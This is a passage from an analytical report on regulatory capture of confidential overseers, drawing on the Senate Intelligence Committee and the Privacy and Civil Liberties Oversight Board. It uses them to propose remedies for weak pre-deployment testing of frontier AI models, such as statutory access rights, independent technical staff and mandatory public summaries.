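# Legal access rights and independent technical staff as remedies for captured confidential oversight: lessons for testing AI models

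## How confidential oversight is captured, and four proposed remedies

Confidential oversight means checking an institution using secret material that the overseer may not freely disclose. Committees of the US Congress oversee the intelligence agencies this way, as government engineers do nuclear weapons plants. The companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, now let some government institutes and private groups test a model before its release (pre-deployment testing). In all these settings the public cannot see the evidence and has to rely on the overseer's judgement, so it matters a good deal whether the overseer stays independent of the party that holds the secrets.

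Capture is an overseer's drift toward serving the interests or adopting the views of the party it oversees. It can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe. Suppose a developer hires a small firm to test a new model for ten days. The contract, written by the developer's lawyers, forbids the firm to disclose what it learns and requires the developer's approval of the final report. On the fourth day the testers ask about some odd behaviour. The developer's engineers reply that a later version has fixed the problem, and with six days left the testers accept this. The firm's report is mildly worded, and the developer hires the firm again for its next model. Over several models, this arrangement can lead to capture.

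Real evaluations can come close to this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

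### What capture means

The idea of capture comes from the study of business regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that as the commission aged it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Samuel Huntington's article *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) and Marver Bernstein's book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) built on that letter. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) went further and argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory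 capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly, as consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under that definition, the invented testing firm is captured only if the developer set out to soften it. Carpenter and Moss list bureaucratic drift, coincidence and mistakes as rival explanations, and they set the bar high because they think observers diagnose capture far too readily. They note that Olney's letter proves only that one interested lawyer predicted the commission's drift. The law journal article *Regulatory Capture* takes nearly the opposite view. It does not count corruption or control as capture, though both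 involve action by the regulated party. It classes bribes and threats to deny reappointment as corruption, and obedience to an interest group as control.

The broader sense, drift with or without intent, suits confidential oversight better because evidence of intent would usually lie in files that outsiders cannot open. It requires less proof, so the warning about hasty diagnosis still applies. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, under which the public would be better off with no regulator or a wholly new one, from weak capture, under which special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but do not eliminate it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. A weakly captured tester may still find real faults. Confidentiality adds the danger that the public will take more comfort from the supervision than the work deserves, an effect Olney saw as an advantage.

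### Three routes to capture

The simplest route to capture is access that the overseen party can withdraw. The holder of the secrets admits the overseer once, for one purpose. The overseer then comes to depend on that access, perhaps because it has built a research programme or has staff who need work. Even without a threat, it knows that a harsh finding could jeopardise the next invitation, so it starts to choose safer questions or softer words. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. This dependence can exist without payment. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model)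 provided by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

A developer can also limit access without cutting it off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that access to non-public information usually comes through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers who limited what evaluators could learn about a model and demanded results on very short deadlines.

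Overseers can also be captured by relying on the overseen party's own explanations. Secrecy removes most of the people who could offer a second opinion, and the material is technical, so the overseer asks that party's staff what it means. They may answer honestly, but they answer from their own point of view, and perhaps only what the overseer thought to ask. After some years, much of the overseer's sense of what is normal and what is alarming has come from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) revisits a 1992 article by Mary Sturtevant, then on the committee's staff. She explained that because the programmes were classified, the staff relied heavily on information from "the very Community we hope to oversee" and had few other sources. Eoyang, a former committee aide quoted in the R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill*,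 compared agency briefings to a game of twenty questions in which officials answered only if the question was exact.

Some dependence of this kind exists in open fields too, but those fields also have journalists, rival experts and aggrieved citizens. Joel Aberbach's 1990 work on Congress, cited in the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, found that the most frequent method of oversight was staff communication with agency personnel. Hiring can deepen the dependence, because the people who understand a secret programme have mostly worked in it. FAS observed that former intelligence employees made up a disproportionate share of the oversight committees' professional staff. They brought knowledge and existing clearances, and possibly a narrow outlook and a hope of returning to their old employers. AI testing has a similar problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool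 of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they contract.

Private reporting is the slowest route to capture. When an overseer reports only in private, outsiders cannot tell a thorough inspection from a hurried one. The overseer then gets little credit for good work or blame for weak work, and has less reason to put in effort or confront the organization it oversees. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for misconduct in agencies, from "fire alarms", in which citizens and interest groups spot it and complain. Classification prevents most fire alarms because it hides the misconduct from the people who would complain. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, counted 23 hearings by the House Intelligence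 Committee in 2005, against 104 by the committee on foreign affairs. Hearings are a rough measure, since much oversight happens in uncounted calls and emails, but Zegart also found that members have a plausible motive for neglecting the work because they can tell voters almost nothing about it.

Confidentiality can hide an overseer's methods as well as its findings. FAS reported that in 2013 the Senate committee stopped its former general counsel from explaining on the record how the committee worked. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, argues for disclosure in AI testing because it lets others judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

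### State secrets and company secrets

Classification is a government's formal marking of information whose release could harm national security. US presidents have set rules for it by executive order. Harry Truman signed one such order in September 1951, and several later versions have replaced it, according to Jason Manosevitz's review of Rahul Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). A security clearance is the executive branch's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified material up to a certain level. Few people hold the highest clearances. When Zegart wrote, a thousand employees of the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, held top secret clearances, but only 73 held the further clearance required for the most sensitive intelligence. Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as a model's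 weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The company decides what to guard and relies largely on contracts and lawsuits to protect it, whereas leaking classified material can lead to prison.

The choice of remedy depends partly on who controls secrecy. In intelligence oversight, the executive branch writes the secrecy rules and grants the clearances, even though it is the party being overseen. A company has no such authority over the state, so a legislature can require it to open its files to an inspector while still shielding them from competitors. Both cases require some secrecy. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, but note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

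### Four remedies

A statutory access right is a power, written in law, to access records, people, sites or systems without the overseen party's consent. It is meant to prevent that party from withdrawing access. A contract can provide some of this protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends clear access rights in the agreement between evaluator and developer, to make it harder for the developer to restrict access during a review. But such a clause lasts only as long as the agreement, and the developer can decline to sign another. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

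Government can also set the testing terms: when a test happens, how long it lasts, how deep the access goes, whether the developer's safeguards against misuse are on or off, and who may publish the results. This remedy addresses rationed access, such as the ten days allowed in the invented case. Terms that bar the developer from vetoing the report would also reduce silence.

Independent technical staff are engineers or scientists who work for the overseer. The overseen party does not choose or pay them and cannot dismiss them. They are meant to end the overseer's dependence on the overseen party's explanations, because they can read a test log or a design drawing themselves. An overseer that cannot employ enough of them may call on a cleared outside expert, a specialist from outside government approved to see secret material for one oversight task.

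The remedy for silence is a mandatory public summary of findings, which the overseer must by law publish with sensitive details removed. This gives outsiders something to criticise. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2025 and 2026 would write some of these remedies into law for AI.

### Why each may fail alone

Overseers who have access but lack expertise get briefings they cannot use. US presidents have disclosed the most sensitive intelligence programmes only to eight senior legislators, who could not take notes or seek expert advice, according to Newsweek. Zegart doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive branch told Congress everything, immediately and in full, because asking good questions requires expertise. Also, a right to demand records helps only if the other side can produce them. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on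 an outside software developer for its own data and failed to give the state auditor complete and credible figures on time.

Long service builds both expertise and familiarity with the agencies. Some defenders of term limits on the intelligence committees say the limits keep members from growing too close to them. But Zegart reports former chairman Bob Graham as saying, in effect, that learning the basics used up half of an eight-year term. The definition of independent technical staff therefore depends on who pays, chooses and dismisses them, not on how long they serve.

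Expert overseers are just as hampered when they lack access. The Government Accountability Office has trained auditors, but when Zegart wrote, the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had kept it from auditing the CIA for more than forty years. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with strong technical staff, could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them achieved at most partial independence.

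An overseer with access and expertise may still change little if it cannot publish. The Senate Intelligence Committee twice voted, with support from both parties, to end a secret satellite programme, and the Appropriations Committee overruled it. The dispute became partly visible to outsiders only in 2004, when Senator John D. Rockefeller IV objected on the Senate floor. Press reports then put the cost at $9.5 billion, up from $5 billion, for satellites that could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. Zegart blames secrecy in part, because the committee could not appeal to the public. Sagar, in Manosevitz's summary, concludes that leakers and whistleblowers check the executive better than Congress does, since legislators who receive secret briefings cannot lawfully reveal them. *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?* (2015) argues that stronger oversight mechanisms lead to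 more secrecy. If that is right, a well-equipped overseer with no duty to publish could leave the public knowing less than before.

A duty to publish also needs to cover the terms of testing, because outsiders cannot judge a test without reading its rules. In September 2026, groups on the left and right were still asking the Trump administration to release its AI security framework, according to Semafor.

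Even an overseer with access, expertise and a duty to publish can be pressured if its members lack protection against removal. They may soften their findings if the overseen party, or a politician friendly to it, can dismiss them or decline to renew their terms. Boards are particularly vulnerable because they need a quorum, the minimum number of members required to act. If enough members are dismissed or enough seats are left unfilled, the board keeps its legal powers but cannot use them. Adan and colleagues treat continuity as a condition of independence that neither autonomy nor technical capability can replace. They focus more on computing power and funding than on dismissal, so their work supports the point only by analogy, and the histories of actual boards provide a better test.

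### Five questions for comparing cases

Asking the same five questions of each overseer makes it possible to compare bodies as different as a nuclear safety board and an AI testing institute. The answer for the invented testing firm follows each question.

1. Who can demand what? The firm can demand only what its contract promises.
2. Who sets the terms? The developer's lawyers do, including the ten days.
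3. Who does the technical work, and who pays them? The firm's own testers do it, for a fee from the developer, and they rely on the developer's engineers to explain anything strange.
4. What must the overseer publish, and who can stop it? The firm has no duty to publish anything, and the developer can stop the whole report.
5. What happens when the overseen party refuses, or when someone removes the overseer? The developer pays no legal penalty for refusing, and it can hire a different firm for the next model.

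## Senate Intelligence Committee designees: a cleared aide for each member

Members of Congress may see classified information by virtue of their office, without a clearance. They have little time to read it, though, and they must read the most sensitive papers in a secure room. On other subjects a senator would give the reading to an aide, but an aide needs a clearance to see classified papers. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the nonprofit watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that in 2020 most members of Congress had nobody on their staff with the clearance that much intelligence work requires. That clearance combines top secret status with eligibility for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns or derives from sensitive intelligence sources and methods.

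A member without such an aide has to rely on staff who answer to the committee's leaders, or on the agencies' own briefers. This gives the staff considerable influence, according to FAS's extracts from a 1992 article by Mary Sturtevant. About a dozen full-time budget staff served the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers, reviewing programmes worth billions of dollars. They gave members most of the detailed recommendations to cut, expand or create programmes, and the members then decided. *Spooks on the Hill*, a 2017 analysis by the news group McClatchy, describes new legislators who rely heavily on former intelligence officers on the staff to guide them through issues and hearings.

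The Senate Intelligence Committee gives each member an aide, known as a designee. The member, not the agencies or the committee's chairman, chooses the designee.

### From Resolution 400 to Resolution 445

The Senate created the committee in 1976 through Senate Resolution 400, after hearings had exposed plots to assassinate foreign leaders and spying on US citizens. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the Senate asked the CIA for "technical assistance" on the legislation, which let CIA officials warn senators of pitfalls and suggest options for oversight. In 2004, after the 9/11 Commission had called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional, the Senate revised the committee's charter through Senate Resolution 445. The guarantee of a designee appears to date from that revision and is now section 15 of Resolution 400. The Congressional Record (2023) reprints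 the amended text.

Section 15 requires the committee to hire one employee for each member as that member's designated representative, and it may hire only the person the member chooses. The committee pays the salary from a budget supplement that the Senate's Committee on Rules and Administration sets. The designee works in the committee's offices. Leaving aside the few senators who sit on it without a vote, the committee has at most fifteen members and therefore at most fifteen designees.

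Designees have the same access as other committee staff to information, records and databases, "as determined by the Chairman and Vice Chairman". This gives the two leaders some control over what a designee reads. They come from opposite parties, and section 15 also divides the personnel budget between them. The chairman controls no more than 60 percent, and the vice chairman, who belongs to the minority, controls at least 40 percent. A majority that wanted to limit oversight therefore could not deny the minority money for staff.

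The executive branch retains some influence over clearances. The committee determines each employee's clearance in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, but the Senate's security office forwards the application to an executive agency for processing. POGO adds that the Senate grants no interim clearances, so a slow agency can delay a new designee's entry to the secure room.

The committee's current rules, in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), carry over from one Congress to the next until the committee changes them. Every member has access at all times to all papers the committee receives. The staff director must keep a numbered registry of classified papers, open to any member, so a senator can at least find out that a document exists. Staff need both a clearance and a "need to know", a reason to see the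 particular item. Under the rules the committee judges that need, but POGO notes that the executive branch holds that the agency where the information originated decides.

The 2025 rules narrowed other senators' access in one respect. Each year's intelligence bill comes with a committee report, whose classified annex gives detailed budget directions. In 2023, committee members and staff could share classified material with any senator or Senate aide who had the clearance and a need to know. They may now share the annex only with the executive branch, the House Intelligence Committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee, unless the chairman and vice chairman, or their staff directors, approve other recipients.

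A designee can see only what the committee obtains. The committee may subpoena witnesses and documents, and by majority vote it may ask the full Senate to enforce a subpoena. For ordinary requests, the charter expresses only the "sense of the Senate" that agencies should hand over what the committee asks for. An investigation also needs a request from five members, so a single senator cannot start one, even with an excellent designee.

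The committee has no general duty to publish its findings. It may vote to release classified information even when the executive branch wants it kept secret. If the President objects personally and in writing within five days, the committee or the Senate's two party leaders may refer the question to the full Senate, which can order the release despite the objection. A designee who has found something alarming therefore needs the support of a committee majority before the public can hear of it, and of a Senate majority as well if the President objects.

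### Members without designees

The House Intelligence Committee has no equivalent. During the 2019 impeachment inquiry into President Trump, in which the committee took a central part, its chairman, Adam Schiff, and its senior Republican, Devin Nunes, had staff with SCI-level clearances. Roll Call's *Staff security clearances may vex House Intelligence members* reported that the other members traditionally had no such aides. In March 2016, eight of the committee's Democrats, led by Jackie Speier, had asked unsuccessfully for $125,000 for clearance reviews so that they could have cleared aides like their Senate counterparts.

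The House had tried the idea on its Appropriations Committee, whose rules in 2009 and 2010 let senior members of both parties each select a staff member who served at that member's pleasure. First Branch Forecast's *Staff Designees on the House Appropriations Committee* (2016) documented the practice while the committee was phasing it out.

Most legislators have had to rely on aides in their personal offices. When the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote its primer, a House member could have two cleared personal aides, and a senator could have two, plus another for work on certain committees such as Armed Services or Foreign Relations. These aides could not get access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) through their personal-office jobs. In April 2019, 284 Senate staff held SCI-level clearances, but only 37 senators had staff who could see such material.

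The U.S. Code's *Assistance to Senators with committee memberships by employees in office of Senator* lets a senator designate an employee of the senator's own office to help with a committee. That employee receives the privileges of the committee's professional staff, including access to all its sessions and files, but the committee may require the appropriate clearance for classified material. As long as personal aides could not become eligible for SCI, the statutory right did not give them access to the most sensitive files.

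In September 2019, Senator Christopher Murphy offered an amendment in the Appropriations Committee that would have required the Office of Senate Security to set up a procedure for senators who oversee highly classified operations to request an SCI-level clearance for one personal aide. He then withdrew it, and Roll Call could not establish why. In November 2021, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told Democrats that a bipartisan rules change could let each senator make one personal aide eligible for that clearance, according to a Politico report relayed by Kyzer on the recruitment site ClearanceJobs.

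Outsiders cannot easily tell how far that change has gone as of 2026. The executive branch has had to report how many people hold clearances, but POGO found no similar requirement for Congress. Designees' positions do not depend on the change, because the committee's charter guarantees them.

### What cleared staff have found

*Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*, joint testimony to Senate appropriators by POGO and the advocacy group Demand Progress, credits designees with making oversight more robust, but it cites no inquiry that a designee started or rescued. There is better evidence for the value of cleared committee staff in general, who have the same kind of access.

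In one example, CIA officials discovered classified information in December 1996 on the unclassified home computer of John Deutch, the agency's former director. Deutch had routinely put highly classified material on machines connected to the internet. The agency did not tell the intelligence committees for more than eighteen months. The Senate Intelligence Committee opened its own inquiry in February 2000, building on a report by the CIA's inspector general. The committee's three-person audit staff conducted more than 30 of the inquiry's interviews and drafted the committee's report. The agency's former general counsel invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination and did not testify.

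The inquiry had practical results. The CIA began to assess what damage the exposed files might have done only after the committee wrote to its director. Congress then closed a gap the case had revealed by widening the notification law, which now requires the CIA's inspector general to tell the committees about inquiries into former directors and other senior officials.

The Senate Intelligence Committee created its audit staff in 1988 as "a credible independent arm". The auditors examined the FBI's surveillance work. The committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1999 for the Intelligence Activities* (1998) reports that they found many instances in which the bureau had failed to address technological challenges, and deficient information systems throughout. The current rules keep an audit team, but only the chairman and vice chairman, acting jointly, can authorize its projects.

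The committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects was a much larger effort. A handful of staff spent several years going through more than six million pages of agency records, according to the committee's summary, published in December 2014. They worked for the committee's majority, so the study provides little evidence about designees. It does show what a small team can do with full files and enough time, and how the overseen party can keep control of the workplace. The staff read the records on computers that the CIA had supplied, and in 2014 the agency's director, John Brennan, apologized to the committee's leaders because some CIA employees had hacked into computers the staff used, according to *Spooks on the Hill*.

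### The Technical Advisory Group

Section 15 sets no requirements for a designee's education or experience beyond those in the clearance and employment rules. On the audit staff, by contrast, anyone with principal responsibility for an audit must be qualified under accepted auditing standards. A senator is likely to choose a designee for trust and political judgement, and that one person then has to follow subjects from satellites to covert action. The designee can notice that the price of an interception system has doubled, but may have to ask the agency's engineers whether the system will work.

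The committee faced technical questions early. Late in 1977 it investigated allegations that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had improperly involved itself in developing an encryption standard for unclassified government data. It interviewed scientists and engineers in government and industry, including some from the NSA and IBM, and drew on more than 200 pages of papers. The committee published a summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, so outside cryptographers could at least dispute its reasoning.

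In 1997 the Senate Intelligence Committee recruited experts of its own by founding the Technical Advisory Group. By May 1998 the group had twenty-two volunteer members, whose fields included computer hardware and software, telecommunications, satellites, physics and chemical engineering. The committee chose each of them from the private sector for expertise in a particular discipline, and many had never worked in the intelligence agencies. A later committee report describes a more mixed group, drawn from both government and industry, with many members who had long intelligence experience.

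The group's best-known work was a 1998 review of the NSA's current and planned operations and its research programmes. The committee called the conclusions "extremely disturbing". The NSA's budgets had fallen for a decade, and the agency had kept up its daily intelligence work by sacrificing modernization. It would enter the new century without the equipment and people it needed even to maintain its existing performance. The group recommended new business practices and more money.

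The NSA's director began an ambitious modernization programme in November 1999, and a computer outage at the agency in January 2000 added urgency. When the group reviewed the agency again that spring, it was more optimistic. The committee made rebuilding the NSA its top priority and shifted money to that effort in its budget recommendations for 2000 and 2001. The work took years, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Activities* (2006) still listed the agency's revitalization among six priorities in the intelligence acts for 2004 and 2005.

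Technical advice changed what the committee did in this case, but this is weaker evidence that the advisers could stand up to an agency, since the NSA had good reason to welcome a finding that it needed more money. The group also criticised the agencies. It reported that the CIA's clandestine service lagged in integrating technical knowledge, and that the agencies had not analysed rigorously enough how to satisfy competing demands for satellite imagery. It also warned that the government planned to collect significantly more imagery than it could process.

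The agencies did not choose these advisers, pay them or control their dismissal. But the advisers were part-time volunteers, and some of those from the satellite or telecommunications industries may have worked for companies that sold to the agencies. Their position was also much less secure than a designee's, because neither Resolution 400 nor the current rules mention the group. The charter lets the committee hire consultants, so its leaders can assemble a technical panel or let it lapse as they choose. Congress, by contrast, wrote the surveillance court's outside advisers into law.

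### Leaks, loyalty and recruitment

The usual objection to clearing more aides is that some will leak. Kyzer notes that congressional staff have leaked before, and Sean Bigley, a security clearance lawyer quoted in the same article, thought the benefits and risks of clearing personal aides might cancel out. Part of POGO's reply is that about 1.2 million executive branch employees and contractors held top secret clearances, compared with 637 Senate staff who held a clearance of any level. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a designee may see secrets from many agencies, while most clearance holders see a small part of one agency's work.

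Committee staff must sign a nondisclosure agreement and may not discuss the committee's work with outsiders, even after they leave, unless the committee permits it. Staff who break these rules can lose their jobs and the committee's sponsorship of their clearances. POGO also proposed better counterintelligence training and making staff subject to criminal prosecution on the same terms as executive branch employees.

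POGO supports both reducing the amount of classified information and clearing more people to read it, though some critics prefer the first. POGO reports that the quantity of information marked top secret or above more than tripled between 2007 and 2017. Legislators cannot wait for that trend to reverse before they check classified programmes. Cost is a minor objection, because the agencies pay for the clearances and the Congressional Budget Office found that an amendment similar to Murphy's would have no budgetary impact.

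Loyalty to one member is a more awkward problem. Under the committee's rules, staff work for the committee as a whole, but section 15 makes each designee one senator's representative. The fifteen designees could each pursue a different agenda, or bring party disputes into work that depends on some trust between the parties. The rules limit this risk partly by having the chairman and vice chairman supervise all staff. But the arrangement is meant to divide loyalty to some degree, because a senator who doubts the chairman's account needs an aide to read the material who does not work for the chairman. Even a loyal designee cannot help when the executive branch closes a briefing to staff.

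Members who choose their own aides can still recruit them from the agencies. McClatchy identified more than 50 people with an intelligence background among the 132 professional staff who had worked for the Senate committee between 2001 and 2017. The true share was probably higher, since McClatchy could not trace dozens of careers across the two chambers' committees. Mieke Eoyang, the former House committee aide, worried about colleagues "getting captured" and having favourite programmes and contractors. Fred Fleitz, a former CIA analyst on the House committee's staff, said a CIA official pressed him in 2009, years after he had left the agency, to accept its analysis of Iran's nuclear programme.

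Former officers bring useful knowledge, and they generally cut their professional ties before joining, Arthur Rizer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told McClatchy. The CIA bars its current employees from serving on either committee. A senator who still prefers an outsider can choose one as designee.

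## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: access and public reports without secure tenure

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. It has its own legal right to the agencies' records, whereas a Senate designee can read only what the committee obtains. It must by law publish as much as secrecy allows, and its reports helped to end one surveillance programme and documented the failure of another. But the board is part of the executive branch, and President Trump removed three of its four members in January 2025.

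PCLOB's *History and Mission* traces the idea for the board to the 9/11 Commission, which found in 2004 that no government office was responsible for checking, across all agencies, whether counterterrorism measures took proper account of liberty. That year Congress created the first version of the board within the Executive Office of the President, with members who served at the President's pleasure. White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report. Lanny Davis, its only Democrat, resigned in May 2007. Later that year Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency within the executive branch. It removed the provision that members served at the President's pleasure but added no rule on dismissal.

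### What the statute provides

The board has a full-time chairman and four part-time members. The President appoints them, with the Senate's consent, to staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Three members make a quorum.

The board's governing law, reprinted in PCLOB's *42 USC 2000ee*, gives it a legal right to see all relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones, and to interview any executive branch employee. The main exception is covert action, which Congress excluded from the board's access in December 2015.

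Enforcement is weaker. The statute sets no penalty for withholding and gives the board no express right to sue. If the board judges that an agency has unreasonably withheld something, it reports the refusal to the agency's head, who must then ensure that the board gets what it needs. An agency head who approved the refusal would therefore be ruling on a complaint about it. The board could still complain to Congress or in public.

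The board needs a subpoena to get records from outside the executive branch, such as from a telephone company, but it cannot issue one itself. A majority of its members must ask the Attorney General, who has thirty days to issue the subpoena or explain in writing why not. The Attorney General heads the department that contains the FBI, one of the agencies the board oversees. Congress tried to make refusals embarrassing by requiring the Attorney General to report them to the judiciary committees. The board's own reports must also list any subpoena request that the Attorney General modified or denied, according to PolicyRisk's annotated copy of the law, *Title 42, §2000ee*.

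Those reports go to the President and Congress at least twice a year. They must include the board's findings, any minority views among its members, and each proposal that the government carried out against the board's advice. The board must make the reports as public as it can while protecting classified information. In practice, an agency reviews any draft that contains its secrets before release. It can withhold classified details but has no power to soften the conclusions.

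Congress funds the board. The 2007 law authorized $5 million for 2008, rising to $10 million for 2011, and whatever sums were necessary after that. The chairman hires the staff. No intelligence agency pays or chooses them, although the law lets the board borrow employees from other agencies.

### Four public reports

The board's first large study examined the NSA's collection of records of most Americans' telephone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had exposed the programme in a leak in June 2013. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The board held classified briefings with the agencies, a public workshop and a public hearing, and examined the cases that officials cited as successes.

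The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215*, published in January 2014, explained that an analyst could start with one suspicious number and follow its contacts three steps out. If every number had 75 contacts that were new to the search, the third step alone would take in more than 420,000 numbers. The board identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the programme and that the government should end it. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented from both conclusions.

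President Obama had announced some limits a few days earlier, including a cut from three steps to two. A federal appeals court held the programme unlawful in May 2015, and the next month Congress ended bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The board can claim only part of the credit, because Snowden's leak had started the debate. But it checked the success stories against classified files, which no journalist could have done.

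In July 2014 the same five members judged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act much more favourably. Section 702 lets the government compel US companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The board reviewed about fifty counterterrorism cases, and in about thirty of them information from Section 702 first identified an unknown suspect or plot. The board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but thought some features, including searches of the collected data for Americans' communications, came close to being unconstitutional. The board made 22 recommendations across its two 2014 reports. In February 2016 it reported that the government had carried out all of them at least in part, or had taken significant steps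 towards doing so.

These verdicts, six months apart, are some evidence against capture. The same members, with the same access, condemned one programme and largely endorsed the other, and both times they gave reasons that outsiders could partly check.

The third report, in February 2020, covered the narrower call-records programme that Congress had created in 2015 to replace bulk collection. The board put the programme's cost at about $100 million over four years. The NSA had written fifteen intelligence reports from the records, and only two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, agents looked into a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The board found no deliberate abuse. The NSA had already shut the programme down in 2019, after technical faults had caused it to receive records it had no right to hold,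 and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The board's report came too late to end the programme, but it gave Congress public information about the programme's cost and results, which legislators seldom get for a secret programme.

The board returned to Section 702 in September 2023, with the law due to expire. The number of foreign targets had grown from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 246,000 in 2022. All five members thought the programme valuable and wanted Congress to renew it, but they disagreed about searches for Americans' communications. The three Democrats in the majority wrote that the government had offered little justification for close to five million such searches by the FBI between 2019 and 2022. Their main recommendation was that the surveillance court approve each search before agents could read the results. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented.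 In April 2024 an amendment to require warrants for such searches failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote, 212 to 212, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years with tighter rules for the FBI.

### XKEYSCORE and the board's technologists

The board spent more than five years studying how the NSA used XKEYSCORE, a tool for searching intercepted internet traffic, in counterterrorism. It approved a classified report in December 2020. In June 2021 one member, Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer and former enforcement chief at the Federal Communications Commission, published an unclassified statement explaining why he had voted against the report.

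LeBlanc compared the report to "a book report". In his view, the board had described the tool without investigating it. He thought it had not looked hard enough at how the NSA collected the traffic, or at what automated techniques such as machine learning might do with it. He also thought it had accepted a legal analysis that ignored recent court decisions, and had paid too little attention to hundreds of compliance incidents in a single year. These charges match the kind of capture in which an overseer comes to rely on the overseen party's explanations, but they are one member's account. Because the report was secret, readers could not compare the dissent with it, and the majority could not quote from it to defend itself.

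The law requires the board to publish its reports to the greatest possible extent, but this duty works badly for a programme like XKEYSCORE, which was still in use and much of what mattered about it was technical and classified. The public got one member's criticism and almost nothing of the report itself. The board could release most of what it wrote in the call-records reports because the government had already acknowledged those programmes in some detail.

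The board was late to add technical experts. The five members who produced the 2014 reports were all lawyers. In 2016 Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, took a temporary post as the board's first technology scholar. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, joined as a member in October 2018. In February 2025 Williams described a professional staff of lawyers, policy analysts and technologists but gave no number. These accounts don't show how many technical experts worked on any particular inquiry.

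Felten was a member when the board approved the XKEYSCORE report that LeBlanc, a fellow member, thought shallow. Having one distinguished computer scientist, serving part-time on a board that decides by majority, evidently did not guarantee an inquiry deep enough for LeBlanc. Still, the board did not borrow its expertise from the NSA, and its members and staff could read technical material themselves if they requested it.

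### Losing the quorum by neglect

Even before any members were dismissed, the board had often been unable to act. After the 2007 law passed, the old members left in January 2008, and the new board had no members until August 2012. Its first chairman took office only in May 2013, a few weeks before Snowden's disclosures. Departures left it without a quorum again from early 2017 until October 2018, and from 2021 until February 2022. The board has had a quorum for only a little more than half of the nineteen years since Congress rebuilt it.

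This happened without any president having to fire a member. Members left or reached the end of their terms, and presidents were slow to nominate successors or the Senate was slow to confirm them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) notes that the law lets members stay on for up to a year after their terms end, which reduces the problem slightly.

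In October 2024, before it last lost its quorum, the board adopted a policy on what work could continue without one. According to Williams, staff could continue substantive analysis and reports, and the board could release that work to the public as long as one member remained.

### The removals of January 2025

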